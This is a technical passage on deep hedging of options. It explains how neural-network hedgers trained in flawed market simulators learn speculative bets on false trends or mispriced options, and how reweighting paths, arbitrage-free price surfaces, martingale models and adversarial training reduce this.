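With CVaR at 50%, Horikawa and Nakagawa found that the gap stayed near zero for every trend they tried. They suggest that this might justify ignoring the trend when a desk trains with CVaR. Their theorem gives little support for that, because under CVaR it applies only where there is nothing to exploit. If some trade has a negative CVaR, doubling it always helps, so no best strategy exists and the theorem does not apply. Otherwise, the best strategy is not to trade.

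In a Black-Scholes market with a trend, there is in theory always something to exploit. Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, point out that such trades exist there at every CVaR level. The simplest is to sell insurance against an unlikely event. Suppose the event has a real probability a and the insurance, which pays 1, costs b. If a is smaller than 1 − α, the seller's CVaR at level α is

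a/(1 − α) − b.

This is negative when the price is more than 1/(1 − α) times the real probability, or 20 times at the 95% level. In a rising market, insurance against a fall costs more than its average payout, and the ratio of price to real probability grows without limit for larger falls. For the earlier share with a 5% trend and 15% volatility, the ratio reaches 20 over 30 days only for a fall of about 26 standard deviations. No simulated path would contain such a fall, so this matters more for the theorem than for a network.

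### The S&P 500 experiment

Most simulators do not allow perfect hedging, and François and colleagues asked whether the learned hedge still contains a speculative component in such simulators. Their simulator with the 15% average return is a GARCH model, in which each day's volatility depends on the previous day's volatility and return. Volatility rises more after a fall in the share price than after an equal rise. Eight networks, each with a different CVaR level, hedged a 63-day at-the-money call sold for 3.16, with the share at 100 and no trading costs.

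| CVaR level in training | Reduction in CVaR compared with delta hedging | Average gain of the difference strategy | CVaR of the difference strategy | R² between the network's holdings and delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.368 | 1.372 | −1.306 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 1.351 | 1.372 | −1.167 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 1.325 | 1.371 | −1.038 | 0.003 |
| 20% | 1.256 | 1.371 | −0.807 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.791 | 1.370 | 0.071 | 0.003 |
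| 85% | 0.129 | −0.039 | 1.208 | 0.773 |
| 90% | 0.128 | −0.225 | 1.599 | 0.816 |
| 95% | 0.121 | −0.369 | 2.121 | 0.808 |

The R² in the last column is the share of the variation in the network's holdings explained by a linear fit to delta. It is practically zero at levels up to 50%, and François and colleagues conclude that these networks mostly abandoned hedging. At levels of 85% and above, the holdings follow delta closely, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

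The five low-level networks probably all held as many shares as they could. The paper does not report their holdings, but their average gains are the same to within 0.002, although their objectives differ a great deal. They share a borrowing limit of 100, which together with the premium of 3.16 pays for 1.03 shares. With the simulator's upward trend, one share gains roughly 4 over the 63 days after financing costs, so a gain of 1.37 corresponds to holding about a third of a share more than delta. A constant holding of 1.03 would exceed delta by a similar amount, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, because delta starts slightly above one half and rises on average as the share climbs. Holding at the limit would also explain the weak negative rank correlation with delta, about −0.27, because interest on the loan slightly exceeds the dividends, so the holding shrinks a little over time while delta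 tends to rise.

Someone who has sold a call and owns a full share holds a covered call. If the share ends above the strike, she keeps roughly the premium, and if it ends below, she bears nearly the whole fall. Selling a put has the same payoff pattern. So if the low-level networks did stay at the position limit, they turned the short call into a bet much like the put selling that Buehler reported from S&P 500 data. The profit comes entirely from the trend, because nothing else about the simulated share's direction is predictable.

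### Why the 50% case escapes the definition

At the 50% level, the network trades in practically the same way as at 1%, yet the difference strategy formally is not a statistical arbitrage. The definition looks at the extra trades alone, whereas training scores them together with the option. Write ρ for CVaR. The CVaR of a combined position is never higher than the sum of the separate CVaRs, so

ρ(difference strategy) ≥ ρ(learned hedge) − ρ(delta hedge).

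If the difference strategy has a negative CVaR, the learned hedge must therefore beat delta, but the reverse does not hold. At the 50% level, the learned hedge beats delta by 0.791 even though the extra trades look slightly risky on their own. CVaR at this level ignores the best half of the outcomes, so giving up large gains for frequent small ones, as a covered call does, does not worsen the network's score.

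When delta hedging is perfect, its result is the same on every path and the two sides are equal. In other markets the two sides can differ, and part of the difference strategy may come from better hedging. A researcher should therefore check the average gain and the match with delta as well as the sign of the CVaR. Either of the first two checks immediately exposes the 50% network.

A positive CVaR is also weak evidence that a hedge is sound, because the difference strategy would normally have one for many departures from the reference hedge, good or bad. For example, if the learned hedge were perfect and the reference hedge were not, the difference strategy would consist of the reference hedge's errors with the sign reversed, and its CVaR would normally be positive.

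That weakens the group's later check, in an appendix to *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface*. There the network hedges a straddle (a call and a put with the same strike) by trading the share and an 84-day call. It is compared with a delta-gamma hedge, which matches both the option position's delta and its gamma, the rate at which delta changes. For networks trained on CVaR at 95%, the difference strategy had a CVaR of 1.721 without trading costs and between 1.583 and 1.782 with them. The paper concludes that the networks only hedge.

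It also reports positive values for networks trained on the semi-mean-square error, which averages squared losses and counts every gain as zero. That measure can never be negative, so no trade could have met the paper's definition of statistical arbitrage. The plotted profits are more useful evidence. They are either symmetric around zero or shifted towards losses, so the extra trades did not make money on average. This evidence is for a strict training objective, though, with an added penalty for paths where the hedge fell far behind the option. The group added this penalty to prevent doubling strategies, in which a trader raises the stake after each loss to win it back.

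The networks still responded to expected returns. The paper attributes part of their departure from the delta-gamma hedge to the networks limiting their option purchases early on, because option buyers pay a risk premium on average. Avoiding that premium is sensible if it is real, but if it is too high in the simulator, the network will buy too little protection, and the difference strategy could still have a positive CVaR at 95%.

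### How the risk measure limits speculation

According to Armstrong and Brigo, a trade with normally distributed gains has a zero or negative CVaR only if its average gain divided by its standard deviation reaches a threshold that depends on the CVaR level. The threshold is 0.35 at the 20% level, 0.80 at 50%, 1.55 at 85% and 2.06 at 95%. The share simulated by François and colleagues has a ratio of about 0.5 over 63 days, if its volatility is inferred from the option's price. Buying and holding it therefore meets the threshold at 20% but falls far short at 85%.

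The horizon matters for the same reason. If Horikawa and Nakagawa's 20 trades were daily, even their steepest trend gave a ratio of only 0.28. Their finding that CVaR at 50% suppresses the effect of the trend may not hold for longer-dated options, and François and colleagues' network is a counterexample.

*Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (Herdegen and Khan, 2020) gives an exact condition for markets with a single trading period. There is no such free reward under CVaR at level α if and only if some martingale measure has probabilities that stay below 1/(1 − α) times the real ones by a fixed margin. For the biased share, the martingale probability of a fall is 50% and the real probability is 40%, a ratio of 1.25. The condition therefore holds at every level above 20%, which matches the threshold found earlier.

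Armstrong and Brigo also prove that no measure of this type is safe in every arbitrage-free market unless it is as strict as looking only at the worst possible outcome. For example, with normal returns and a ratio of 2.5, CVaR would fail at any level below about 98.4%, including the 97.5% that banking regulators use. A ratio of 2.5 is implausible for a share but not for a faulty simulator with options. The one-year calls priced at 20% volatility, on a share whose actual volatility was 15%, had a ratio of six. Armstrong and Brigo also examined S&P 500 options under several probability models. CVaR was ineffective even at very high levels under some plausible models with frequent extreme moves, including a GARCH model fitted to past returns. So the good behaviour at 95% in a market with one share may not carry over to a market with options.

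Another approach is to stop rewarding gains. François and colleagues suggest measures that count only losses, and accept that the strategy would then be less profitable. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents for Option Hedging*, note that deep hedging may allow a speculative component. Their method's reward penalises any gap between the portfolio and the option's payoff, whether the portfolio is worth more or less.

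With a symmetric penalty, the network ignores the trend in the biased share if the premium is correct. Suppose the seller of the call received the correct premium of 5 and trains on the average squared result. Holding half a share gives a result of exactly zero whether the share rises or falls, so the network learns to hold 0.5. If she received 6, it would learn to hold 0.48, betting against the trend and giving up 0.04 on average, because the penalty counts a surplus as an error. If she received only 4, it would hold 0.52 to win back part of the shortfall. These distortions are much smaller than the extra 0.203 under entropic utility, but the premium has to be roughly right for them to stay small.

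Armstrong and Tatlow (2024), in *Deep Gamma Hedging*, trained networks to hedge an option they had sold by trading the share and a second option. The training loss was the largest absolute profit or loss on any path, so it penalised profits as much as losses. Every option price came from the Black-Scholes formula with 20% volatility, but the share's actual volatility varied between paths, from 0 to 30% with an average of 15%. A trader could therefore make money on average by selling options and hedging them with the share.

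Without trading costs, the network's holdings approached the gamma hedge as trading became more frequent, which means it bought back most of the profitable exposure to volatility. Scaled to a strike of 100, its largest error over 100,000 paths was 0.49, compared with 6.17 for delta hedging and 0.03 for exact gamma hedging. When trades in both instruments cost 0.5%, the network's largest error was 1.60, while the gamma hedge's rose to 8.62.

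The experiment does not show that the symmetric penalty made the network avoid the bet. The loss also depended only on the worst path, and volatility exceeded 20% on about a third of the paths, where sellers of options tend to lose. A network trained to minimise its worst loss, with no penalty on gains, might well have avoided the bet too. Armstrong and Tatlow also trained networks on the average absolute result, but in those runs the share had 20% volatility and no trend, so there was no false profit to be made. Training a network on the average absolute result with the mismatched volatility would separate the two explanations.

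### A hedge that stays below delta

A learned hedge can also differ persistently from delta because it corrects delta. In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) trained agents on recorded S&P 500 option prices, so a simulator fault could not explain any gap. Each agent owned a call and sold the index short against it. Its reward fell with daily losses but did not rise with gains. Zernikov tested the agents in each year from 2015 to 2023, always on data from after the training period.

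In every year, the agents' average short position was smaller than the Black-Scholes delta. The gap ranged from 0.009 of the index in 2017 to 0.052 in 2020 and averaged about 0.03. The difference between the two hedges is thus a small bet on a rising index. Because the backtest had no trading costs, the agent's extra profit each day was exactly that day's gap times the change in the index. The agents made more on average than the delta hedge in eight of the nine years, but they did so by holding a slightly smaller short position in a mostly rising index, which is not evidence of better hedging.

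There is a well-known reason to hold less than delta all the same. When the S&P 500 rises, implied volatility usually falls, so a call gains less than its delta predicts. The hedge with the smallest variance is

h = Δ + ν · Cov(dσ, dS)/Var(dS),

where ν, called vega, is the change in the option's price per unit of volatility, and dσ and dS are the changes in volatility and in the index. Take a three-month at-the-money call with the index at 100 and a volatility of 20%. Its delta is 0.52, and it loses 0.20 for each percentage point by which volatility falls. If volatility falls by a quarter of a point whenever the index rises by 1, the call gains only 0.47, and 0.47 is the right hedge.

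Both explanations imply a hedge below delta, but by different amounts. Suppose the index is at 100 and gains 0.04 a day on average, about 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 1, and the best hedge leaves an unrelated daily error of 0.1. Zernikov's figures for the delta hedge imply errors of roughly this size. Reducing the short position by a adds 0.04a to the average result and raises the standard deviation to √(0.01 + a²). If results are normally distributed, the average daily loss, counting gains as zero, is approximately 0.4 times the standard deviation, minus half the average result, and is smallest at a = 0.005. This trend therefore accounts for about a sixth of the average gap, whereas the volatility correction can easily account for all of it.

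The agents' behaviour in different conditions also suggests that they learned a correction rather than a bet on the trend. The gap they learned tended to grow when the index was volatile, whereas a bet on the trend should shrink, because the same expected gain then carries more risk. Zernikov approximated each year's agent with a short formula, and the one for 2016 lowers the at-the-money hedge by about 0.05 when implied volatility is 20% and by 0.09 when it is 40%. Multiplying delta by a constant chosen on the previous year's data worked less well, with significantly higher downside variance than the agent in six of the nine years.

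Zernikov also compared the agents with a standard volatility correction, modelled on work by Hull and White and fitted to the year before each test. On the reward used in training, the correction did almost as well as the agents on average; it was significantly better in two years and significantly worse in two. The agents did better on downside variance, and Zernikov concludes that the correction explains part of the direction of the learned hedge but not its full performance.

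The agent's results in bad years don't show whether it was betting on rising prices or correcting for the usual volatility response, since either would have failed in the same way. In 2022 the index fell by 19.9%, and changes in implied volatility did little to offset the calls' losses. On days when the index and the call both fell, the agent's short position recovered 92% of the average loss on the call, compared with 101% for delta. In 2023 the link between the index and volatility almost vanished, but the agent still held a smaller short position than the delta hedge, and the variance of its results was 69% higher. The standard correction also raised the variance that year, by 31%, so an increase alone is not evidence of speculation. The agent's larger increase could partly reflect unnecessary exposure to the index.

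Hedging a sold call would separate the explanations much better. The seller buys the index as a hedge, so a bet on rising prices would make her hold more than delta, while the volatility correction would still make her hold less. The 95% network of François and colleagues hedged a sold call in a market with a strong upward trend, and its difference strategy lost 0.369 on average. The network must therefore have held about a tenth of a share less than delta on average. This is the opposite of a bet on the trend, and it fits a simulator in which volatility rises when the share price falls. Zernikov tested only purchased calls. Repeating the training with sold calls would show whether those agents also stay below delta when doing so loses money in a rising market.

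## Removing the false profit from the training market

A desk that has found a false profit can sometimes repair the fault behind it, for example by shortening the time steps. Repair is harder when the profit comes from small errors in many fitted coefficients. Three general remedies do not require knowing which number is wrong. The researcher can construct option prices so that they never contradict each other, change how much each simulated path counts, or simulate from a martingale model to begin with. The remedies remove different faults:

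| Fault in the simulator | Consistent option prices | Reweighted paths | Martingale model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option prices that contradict each other | removed | remains | removed |
| False trend in the share | remains | removed | removed |
| Options priced above the share's actual volatility | remains | removed if the trade loses on enough paths | removed |
| Wrong volatility when the network trades only the share | remains | remains | remains |

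The last fault offers no profit, so a remedy aimed at profit cannot correct it.

### Option prices that cannot contradict each other

This remedy has to come first because reweighting the paths cannot fix contradictory prices. The pair of calls that gains at least 0.5 on every path also gains at least 0.5 on average under any weights.

In their 2021 simulator, Buehler and colleagues generated discrete local volatilities and calculated the option prices from them. The local volatility σ at strike K satisfies

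σ² = 2θ/(K²κ),

where θ is the rate at which the call's price rises with maturity and κ is the price's convexity in the strike. The calendar condition requires that θ is not negative, and the butterfly condition requires the same of κ. The earlier calls with strikes 95, 100 and 105 cost 7.5, 5.2 and 2.5, which gives κ = (7.5 − 10.4 + 2.5)/25 = −0.016. The calls that cost 5.98 for three months and 5.64 for six months give θ = −1.36. No real volatility fits either set of prices if the other quantity is positive.

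The simulator goes in the opposite direction, from volatilities to prices. Suppose a share costs 100 and can only be at 90, 100 or 110 in three months. A call with strike 90 is then worth 10 and a call with strike 110 is worth nothing. If the local volatility at 100 is 20%, the price C of the 100 call has to satisfy

C = ½ × 0.2² × 100² × 0.25 × (10 − 2C)/10²,

so C is 2.5. This price corresponds to probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% for the three outcomes. A higher volatility moves the price towards 5 and a lower one towards zero, but every positive volatility gives valid probabilities. Repeating the step for the next three months gives 3.75, and this second price can never be lower than the first. A generator can therefore output any positive numbers it likes. Buehler and colleagues simulated the logarithms of the volatilities, which guarantees positive values.

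This construction can fail between the strikes on the grid. Drawing a straight line between the prices of the 100 and 110 calls gives a 105 call a price of 1.25. A butterfly that buys one 100 call and one 110 call and sells two 105 calls then costs nothing. If the share can only end on the grid, the butterfly also pays nothing. If the simulator lets the share end at 105, the butterfly can make money but cannot lose any. This problem is hard to avoid because an option bought at a grid strike today is usually off the grid tomorrow, when the share has moved.

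Buehler, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *SANOS*, remove this weakness by smoothing the grid. Their model price for a call with strike K is

C(K) = Σ qᵢ · BS(Kᵢ, K, V),

where qᵢ is the probability of grid point Kᵢ and BS is the Black-Scholes price of a call with strike K on a share that starts at Kᵢ and has total variance V. In effect, the share lands on a grid point and then moves a little further at random. With the three probabilities above and a smoothing volatility of 2%, the butterfly around 105 costs 0.61 instead of nothing. The probabilities must be consistent from one maturity to the next, but a second version of the model replaces them with local volatilities and again needs only positive inputs.

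Penalised generators, by contrast, still produced violations on about one surface in ten. The strict construction does not seem to reduce accuracy much. *DYSANOS* (Buehler, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reports that SANOS placed 91.4% of about 1,000 S&P 500 option prices between the market's bid and ask prices on one day in May 2025.

DYSANOS extends the model to whole paths of daily surfaces and shows how much profit can remain when no surface contains a contradiction. The simulator draws the share's daily move from the distribution implied by one-day options, so it adds no trend to the share. But when Buehler and colleagues measured the average returns of the share and 48 options on each of 25 days, 984 of the 1,225 averages were more than five standard errors from zero. One call with 20 days to maturity lost 5.4% of its price on average, so a network would learn to sell it.

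### Weighting each path by marginal utility

Reweighting keeps the simulated paths but changes how much each one counts. The researcher first trains a network to trade with nothing to hedge, then gives more weight to the paths on which it loses money and less to those on which it gains.

Buehler and colleagues derive the weights from a utility function u, which rises with the final gain but ever more slowly. The first training run looks for the strategy δ and the amount of cash y that maximise

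E[u(y + g(δ)) − y],

where g(δ) is the trading gain. Call the best pair δ⁰ and y⁰, and give each path the weight W = u′(y⁰ + g(δ⁰)). This is the marginal utility on that path, the amount that one more unit of money would add. At the optimum, no small change in the cash or the strategy can improve the result. For the cash, this means that the weights average one. For a small extra purchase on day k, made only when the market is in some state A, it means that

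E[W · 1_A · (Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ)] = 0,

where 1_A is one in state A and zero otherwise. The weighted average gain is therefore zero from every state on every day, and the weights define a martingale measure. They are all positive because u always rises, so no path drops out.

For exponential utility, W is the same weight exp(−λg(δ⁰))/E[exp(−λg(δ⁰))] that split the learned hedge into two parts earlier. A short calculation then shows that not trading is the best strategy left. For any other strategy η,

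E_W[exp(−λg(η))] = E[exp(−λg(δ⁰ + η))] / E[exp(−λg(δ⁰))] ≥ 1,

because δ⁰ already makes the average in the denominator as small as possible. The entropic utility of η is minus the logarithm of the left side divided by λ, so it cannot be above zero, which is the score for never trading.

In the example of the share that moves from 100 to 110 or 90, the first network buys 0.203 of a share at λ = 0.1. It gains 2.03 if the price rises and loses 2.03 if it falls. The resulting weights are 0.833 for a rise and 1.25 for a fall. If 60,000 of 100,000 simulated paths rise and 40,000 fall, each group now counts as 50,000. A second network with nothing to hedge gains or loses 10h by holding h shares. It minimises ½e⁻ʰ + ½eʰ, so it chooses h = 0. With a short call to hedge, it holds exactly half a share.

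λ does not affect these weights, because they depend only on the product of λ and the gain, and doubling λ halves the position. The choice of utility function can matter when there are more than two outcomes. Buehler and colleagues also use u(x) = (1 + λx − √(1 + λ²x²))/λ, whose slope never exceeds 2, so no path can count more than twice as much as a path with zero gain. CVaR is unsuitable because it would give zero weight to paths with gains above a threshold.

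Weights computed with entropic utility also help a network that later trains on CVaR. In the earlier example, where the desk had a 50% chance of owing 100, the network bought five biased shares, though it bought none when its position was empty. After reweighting, the shares have no expected gain, and buying them no longer lowers CVaR.

### Which paths gain weight

When options are priced at 20% volatility but the share's volatility is only 15%, the best empty-position strategy loses on paths with unusually large moves, so the formula gives those paths more weight. Buehler and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment with 100,000 paths, where the 0.1% with the highest weights had high realised volatility and the 0.1% with the lowest weights had low realised volatility. Reweighting keeps the option prices fixed and raises the share's volatility to match them.

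This would be impossible in continuous time, because every path has a volatility of exactly 15% and changing the weights cannot create new paths. With daily steps, realised volatility varies by chance. Over 30 days, about 0.5% of paths have a realised volatility of 20% or more, or roughly 540 paths in a simulation of 100,000. Over a year, the chance that a path's realised volatility is that high is less than one in a trillion.

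Reweighting therefore fails for the one-year calls in the earlier example. The seller's average profit was six standard deviations above zero, so probably none of 100,000 simulated paths would show a loss. If none did, the trade would be riskless on the simulated sample, even though it can lose money in theory, and no set of positive weights could remove the profit. In practice, training would stop at a position limit or at the end of its schedule, with the weights concentrated on the few paths with the smallest gains and part of the profit remaining. Losing paths are too rare for simulating more paths to help, so the researcher has to correct the volatility or the option prices.

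### Near-martingale measures

With trading costs, Buehler and colleagues let the first network pay them and calculate the weights from its gains after costs. The calculation above still works, because two strategies traded separately never cost less than the combined strategy. The result is a near-martingale measure, under which each instrument satisfies

price − selling cost ≤ average final value ≤ price + buying cost.

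Some trend usually remains. If the first network bought an instrument, the instrument's remaining expected gain equals the cost of buying it. If the network sold, the instrument's expected loss equals the cost of selling it. For the biased share with a cost of 1, the best holding is 0.102 of a share, and the weights lower the chance of a rise from 60% to 55%. The share then gains 1 on average, which equals the buying cost.

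This is enough to make an empty position unprofitable, but a hedge can still contain speculation. At λ = 0.1 and a cost of 1, the seller of the call should hold 0.40 of a share if the coin is fair. The network holds 0.60 without reweighting and 0.50 with the near-martingale weights, so half of the excess remains. When the cost is 2, the first network does not trade, so the weights do not change and the whole excess remains.

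Computing the weights with a smaller cost than the real one reduces the problem. With a cost of 0.1, the chance of a rise is still 50.5%, but this adds only 0.01 to the seller's holding. Buehler and colleagues recommend keeping the cost positive to discourage needless trades during the search, and setting it below the real cost to leave room for numerical errors.

### The 2021 experiments

In the simulator fitted to European data, Buehler and colleagues computed weights from 100,000 paths of 30 days with a proportional cost of 0.001. The network had two layers of 64 units. On fresh paths, the average gain on each call and put was flat after reweighting and lay within the trading cost. They then trained a second network, with an empty position, on the reweighted paths at a cost of 0.002. Its gains were tightly centred on zero under both the exponential utility and the slower-rising alternative.

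A network with a different design and a lower trading cost would be a stricter test. The second network had the same design as the first, so it might miss the same profits. At twice the trading cost, a network would also not trade on any remaining trend between 0.001 and 0.002.

In the digital-option experiment described earlier, which used a learned generator, the hedge trained on reweighted paths had thinner-tailed results than the ordinary hedge, even though both were scored on the original, unweighted paths. The ordinary hedge could still collect the false profit on those paths, but only by taking more risk.

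The team then altered the probabilities of the simulated paths to test the hedges in markets that differed from the simulator. They chose changes that hurt the ordinary hedge, with relative entropies of 0.05 and 0.5. For a single share with 15% volatility, this is equivalent to lowering its yearly trend by about 14 and 43 percentage points for the 30 days. The ordinary hedge performed much worse even at 0.05, while the reweighted hedge's results hardly changed. This is good evidence that reweighting protects against errors in the trend, but weaker evidence that it protects against other errors, because the team did not search for the changes that would hurt the reweighted hedge most.

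### Forty-eight options at once

The DYSANOS experiment is a much harder case. Buehler and colleagues simulated 100,000 paths and let the network trade on 25 days in the share and 48 options (12 strikes at each of four maturities). They computed the weights in two steps.

The first step was to find the smallest change of weights that made all 1,225 average returns exactly zero, but this did not remove all the false profit. The team trained a network on half the paths to find profitable trades from the state of the market, measured its gains on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Under the first set of weights, its average gain was still 41 standard errors above zero. An option can be fairly priced on average but cheap on some days and expensive on others, like the earlier share that tended to repeat its last move.

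The second step used the marginal-utility method, with a network that received the full state of the market as input and paid a tenth of the assumed trading costs. Afterwards, the average gain in the same test was 0.45 standard errors below zero, so the test detected no remaining profit.

The reweighted sample was about as informative as 33,380 equally weighted paths, a third of the original number. In the example with the biased share, it would be 96% of the original number. Reweighting harms estimates of rare losses most, because they may depend on a few heavily weighted paths.

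The team fitted the weights with a 56,709-parameter network and tested them on the same 100,000 paths. The test halves were new to the network that searched for profit, but the weights had already been fitted to them. This is acceptable for training a hedge on those paths. But the weights do not carry over to new paths, so they cannot provide a fresh reweighted sample for testing the hedge.

Buehler and colleagues call the procedure "brittle" and unsuitable for production. It took several hours on a fast graphics processor and needed manual adjustments, and the final training runs did not meet strict convergence criteria. The result also covers only the 49 instruments. If the hedging network can trade an option with another strike, it may find a profit that the weights did not remove.

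### When the first network misses part of the profit

Reweighting removes only the profit that the first network has found. Suppose training on the biased share stops when the network buys 0.10 of a share instead of the optimal 0.203. The weights then lower the chance of a rise only to 55.1%, so half the trend remains and a second network would buy the remaining 0.103 of a share. Yet the first network's average of exp(−λG), where G is its final gain, was within 0.53% of the lowest possible value. A difference of that size can easily be missed on a loss curve that looks flat.

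The bound from Buehler and colleagues, log(1 + ε)/λ for a relative shortfall of ε and risk aversion λ, limits the remaining profit to 0.053, about a quarter of the original 0.204. The bound is small for a very risk-averse desk, but at λ = 0.01 the same shortfall allows a profit worth up to 0.53. The second training run should therefore use the same objective and risk aversion as the final hedge. If that run produces a profit, the researcher can multiply the two sets of weights and test again. Without trading costs, this is equivalent to adding the second network's trades to the first's.

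### Training in a martingale model

With a martingale model, the researcher doesn't need to search for a profit to remove. The researcher chooses a formula for the share's movements that gives the share no expected gain, and prices every option at its average payoff under that formula. No trade then has an expected gain before costs, if the code calculates the averages correctly. Replacing negative variances with zero, for example, could bring a profit back.

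In *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026) trained a network in this way on paths from the Heston model, then tested it on real option prices. The network hedged a sold at-the-money call by trading the underlying share or index and a second call with a later maturity. Its only inputs were prices, its own holdings and the time to maturity, all of which are available in a real market.

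The reward for each step was the gain minus λ times the squared gain. This reward alone does not prevent speculation, because a network that finds a small trend can raise its average reward by betting on it. The martingale model removes the trend, so the network can improve only by reducing its risk or trading costs.

In a simulation without trading costs, the network closely reproduced the model's hedge in both instruments. When option trades cost 5%, it spent 0.25 on them for a share priced at 100, compared with 0.66 for the model hedge. Its results varied slightly more, with a standard deviation of 0.48 against 0.42. A network should learn sensible departures from the standard hedge like this one.

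For the test on real data, Colombi and colleagues fitted the Heston model to S&P 500 option prices on each of 251 days in 2018 and trained the network on 360,000 simulated 60-day paths. They then tested it, without retraining, on 1,193 options from January 2019 to July 2022. They compared it with two hedges that traders commonly use. The delta hedge trades only the index, and the delta-vega hedge also uses the second option to offset changes in implied volatility. The table shows the standard deviation of the total result, as a percentage of the initial index level.

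| Test data | Delta | Delta-vega | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated paths | 1.286 | 0.582 | 0.481 |
| S&P 500, all years | 1.174 | 0.560 | 0.484 |
| 2019 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.306 |
| 2020 | 2.182 | 1.032 | 0.718 |
| 2021 | 0.581 | 0.255 | 0.378 |
| 2022 | 0.319 | 0.365 | 0.458 |

On the simulated paths, the network lost 0.042 on average and paid 0.041 in costs, so before costs it made practically nothing from trading, as a hedge without speculation should in a martingale market. On the real data, it gained 0.051 on average after costs. But the 1,193 options come from only 15 separate periods, and Colombi and colleagues say this average is indistinguishable from zero.

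The overall reduction in risk compared with the delta-vega hedge depends heavily on 2020. The network's results varied more than those of the delta-vega hedge in 2021 and 2022, and more than even those of the delta hedge in 2022. The likely reason is that volatility in the Heston model returns to a long-run level, so a change in current volatility affects short-dated options more than long-dated ones. The seller of a short-dated option then needs more of the long-dated option to offset the change.

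The network carried this rule over to the real market. It held 0.77 of the second option on average, compared with 0.70 for the delta-vega hedge. The extra holding gains when implied volatility rises, which probably helped in the crash of early 2020. A difference strategy based on that year could make the network's trades look like a bet on volatility, although it had trained in a market where such a bet earned nothing. Removing false profit does not remove the model's other errors, and Colombi and colleagues acknowledge that the network probably inherits them.

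The study did not train a comparable network on paths with a trend, so it does not measure how much the martingale model improved the hedge. It does show that a network can learn a usable hedge without training on paths with realistic average returns. Reweighting has the advantage that it can start from a simulator fitted to real market behaviour and change only the probabilities of the paths. A martingale model is simpler and more reliable, but its formula limits how realistic its paths can be.

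### The loss of real risk premiums

Both reweighting and martingale models remove real premiums along with false ones. For the biased share, a desk that trains without the trend gives up 0.20 of its score if the trend is real and avoids losing 0.20 if it is false. If those are the only two possibilities, removing the trend is better unless the desk thinks it is more likely real than false. A desk whose only mandate is to hedge has another reason to remove it.

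With options, removing a real premium from the training market can make the hedge worse as well as giving up a profitable bet. Suppose that options trade at 20% volatility, the share moves at 15%, and the difference is a lasting premium. A network trained without the premium treats a one-year call at 7.97 as fairly priced, although its average payoff is 5.98. It will buy such calls for small reductions in risk, losing an average of 1.99 on each. It also learns to hedge a sold call with the share using the delta for 20% volatility. As shown earlier, that hedge makes the seller's result vary much more from path to path than the delta for 15% would.

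François and colleagues kept the premium in their simulator when they hedged with options. Colombi and colleagues point out that a researcher who does this must check whether the network is collecting risk premiums.

Near-martingale weights can keep part of a premium. The weights leave a trend equal to the trading cost in the first run, so a desk could set that cost for each instrument to the premium it trusts. The biased share has a simulated gain of 2, so a desk that believes in a gain of only 1 would set the cost to 1 and get a 55% chance of a rise. If it then trains the hedge with the real, lower trading cost, the network will still speculate, but on a trend the desk chose rather than the one in the historical record.

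## Testing and training on altered markets and real data

Researchers usually test a trained network on fresh paths from the simulator that produced its training paths. As the example of the biased share showed, this test cannot reveal an artefact, because the fresh paths contain it too. Testing on 10 million paths instead of 100,000 would cut the standard error of the network's score from 0.006 to 0.0006, but the score would be just as misleading.

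Testing on fresh paths reveals overfitting. He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, trained networks on 5,000 to 100,000 paths from a Heston model and tested them on the same million fresh paths. The average CVaR fell from 6.21 with 5,000 training paths to 1.95 with 100,000. Once a network has enough training paths, a good test score mostly shows that it has learned its simulator.

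Networks with similar test scores can behave very differently in another market. In *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity*, Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to hedge a straddle over 64 days, each in a different simulator. In one simulator, each path kept a single random volatility throughout. In the other, the volatility had a 1% chance each day of changing to a new random value. Each network did slightly better than the other in the simulator it was trained in. The researchers then gave both networks data from a calm market and raised the volatility just as trading began. The network trained with constant volatilities lost much more than the other.

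### Attacking the training paths

He and colleagues looked for small changes to the paths that would hurt a trained network most. Their attack calculates how the loss on each path responds to each day's price, then moves every price after the first in the direction that raises the loss. If path n moves by at most bₙ on any day, the attack must satisfy

((1/N) Σ bₙᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ δ,

where N is the number of paths, δ the permitted size of the attack and p a constant above 1. Paths on which the loss is more sensitive to prices get larger shifts. For example, with p = 2 and δ = 0.1, two paths with sensitivities of 1 and 3 would move by 0.045 and 0.134. The full attack repeats this step 20 times.

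In adversarial training, the program repeatedly attacks the current network and updates its weights to reduce the loss on the shifted paths. The table shows the CVaR in the Heston market. Its two columns come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| Size of attack δ | Ordinary training | Adversarial training with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 2.45 | 2.25 |
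| 0.3 | 4.58 | 3.12 |
| 0.5 | 8.07 | 4.32 |

If the share starts at 100, as in the 2018 experiment, an attack of 0.5 moves prices by about half a percent and quadruples the ordinary network's loss. Adversarial training prevents almost half of that loss, but raises the loss by about 3% when there is no attack. Attacks below 0.1 barely changed the covariances and autocorrelations of the prices, so a researcher who compared only those statistics with market data would probably miss the attacks.

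These losses show that the network is sensitive to changes in the paths, but not that it was exploiting an artefact. Its CVaR without the attack was 1.93. Buehler and colleagues found a similar value in 2018, 1.94 at the 50% level, in a market where no trade had an expected gain, so there was probably little false profit for the network to make.

Adversarial training can reduce a speculative bet if the attack is large enough. Suppose the network has nothing to hedge and the attack can lower the final price of the biased share by δ on every path. Each share bought then earns δ less, just as it would with a trading cost of δ. An attack or a trading cost of 1 halves the bet, and one of 2 stops it.

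The attacks that He and colleagues selected were much smaller. They chose the δ that performed best on validation paths from the same simulator, and this value fell as the training set grew. With 100,000 paths, it was 0.01 for attacks on the share price alone. An attack of that size would remove only 0.01 of the 0.60 that a false 5% trend earns over 30 days. If the simulator has a false trend, betting on it also makes money on the validation paths, which favours a small δ. Choosing δ this way therefore guards against overfitting but not against faults in the simulator.

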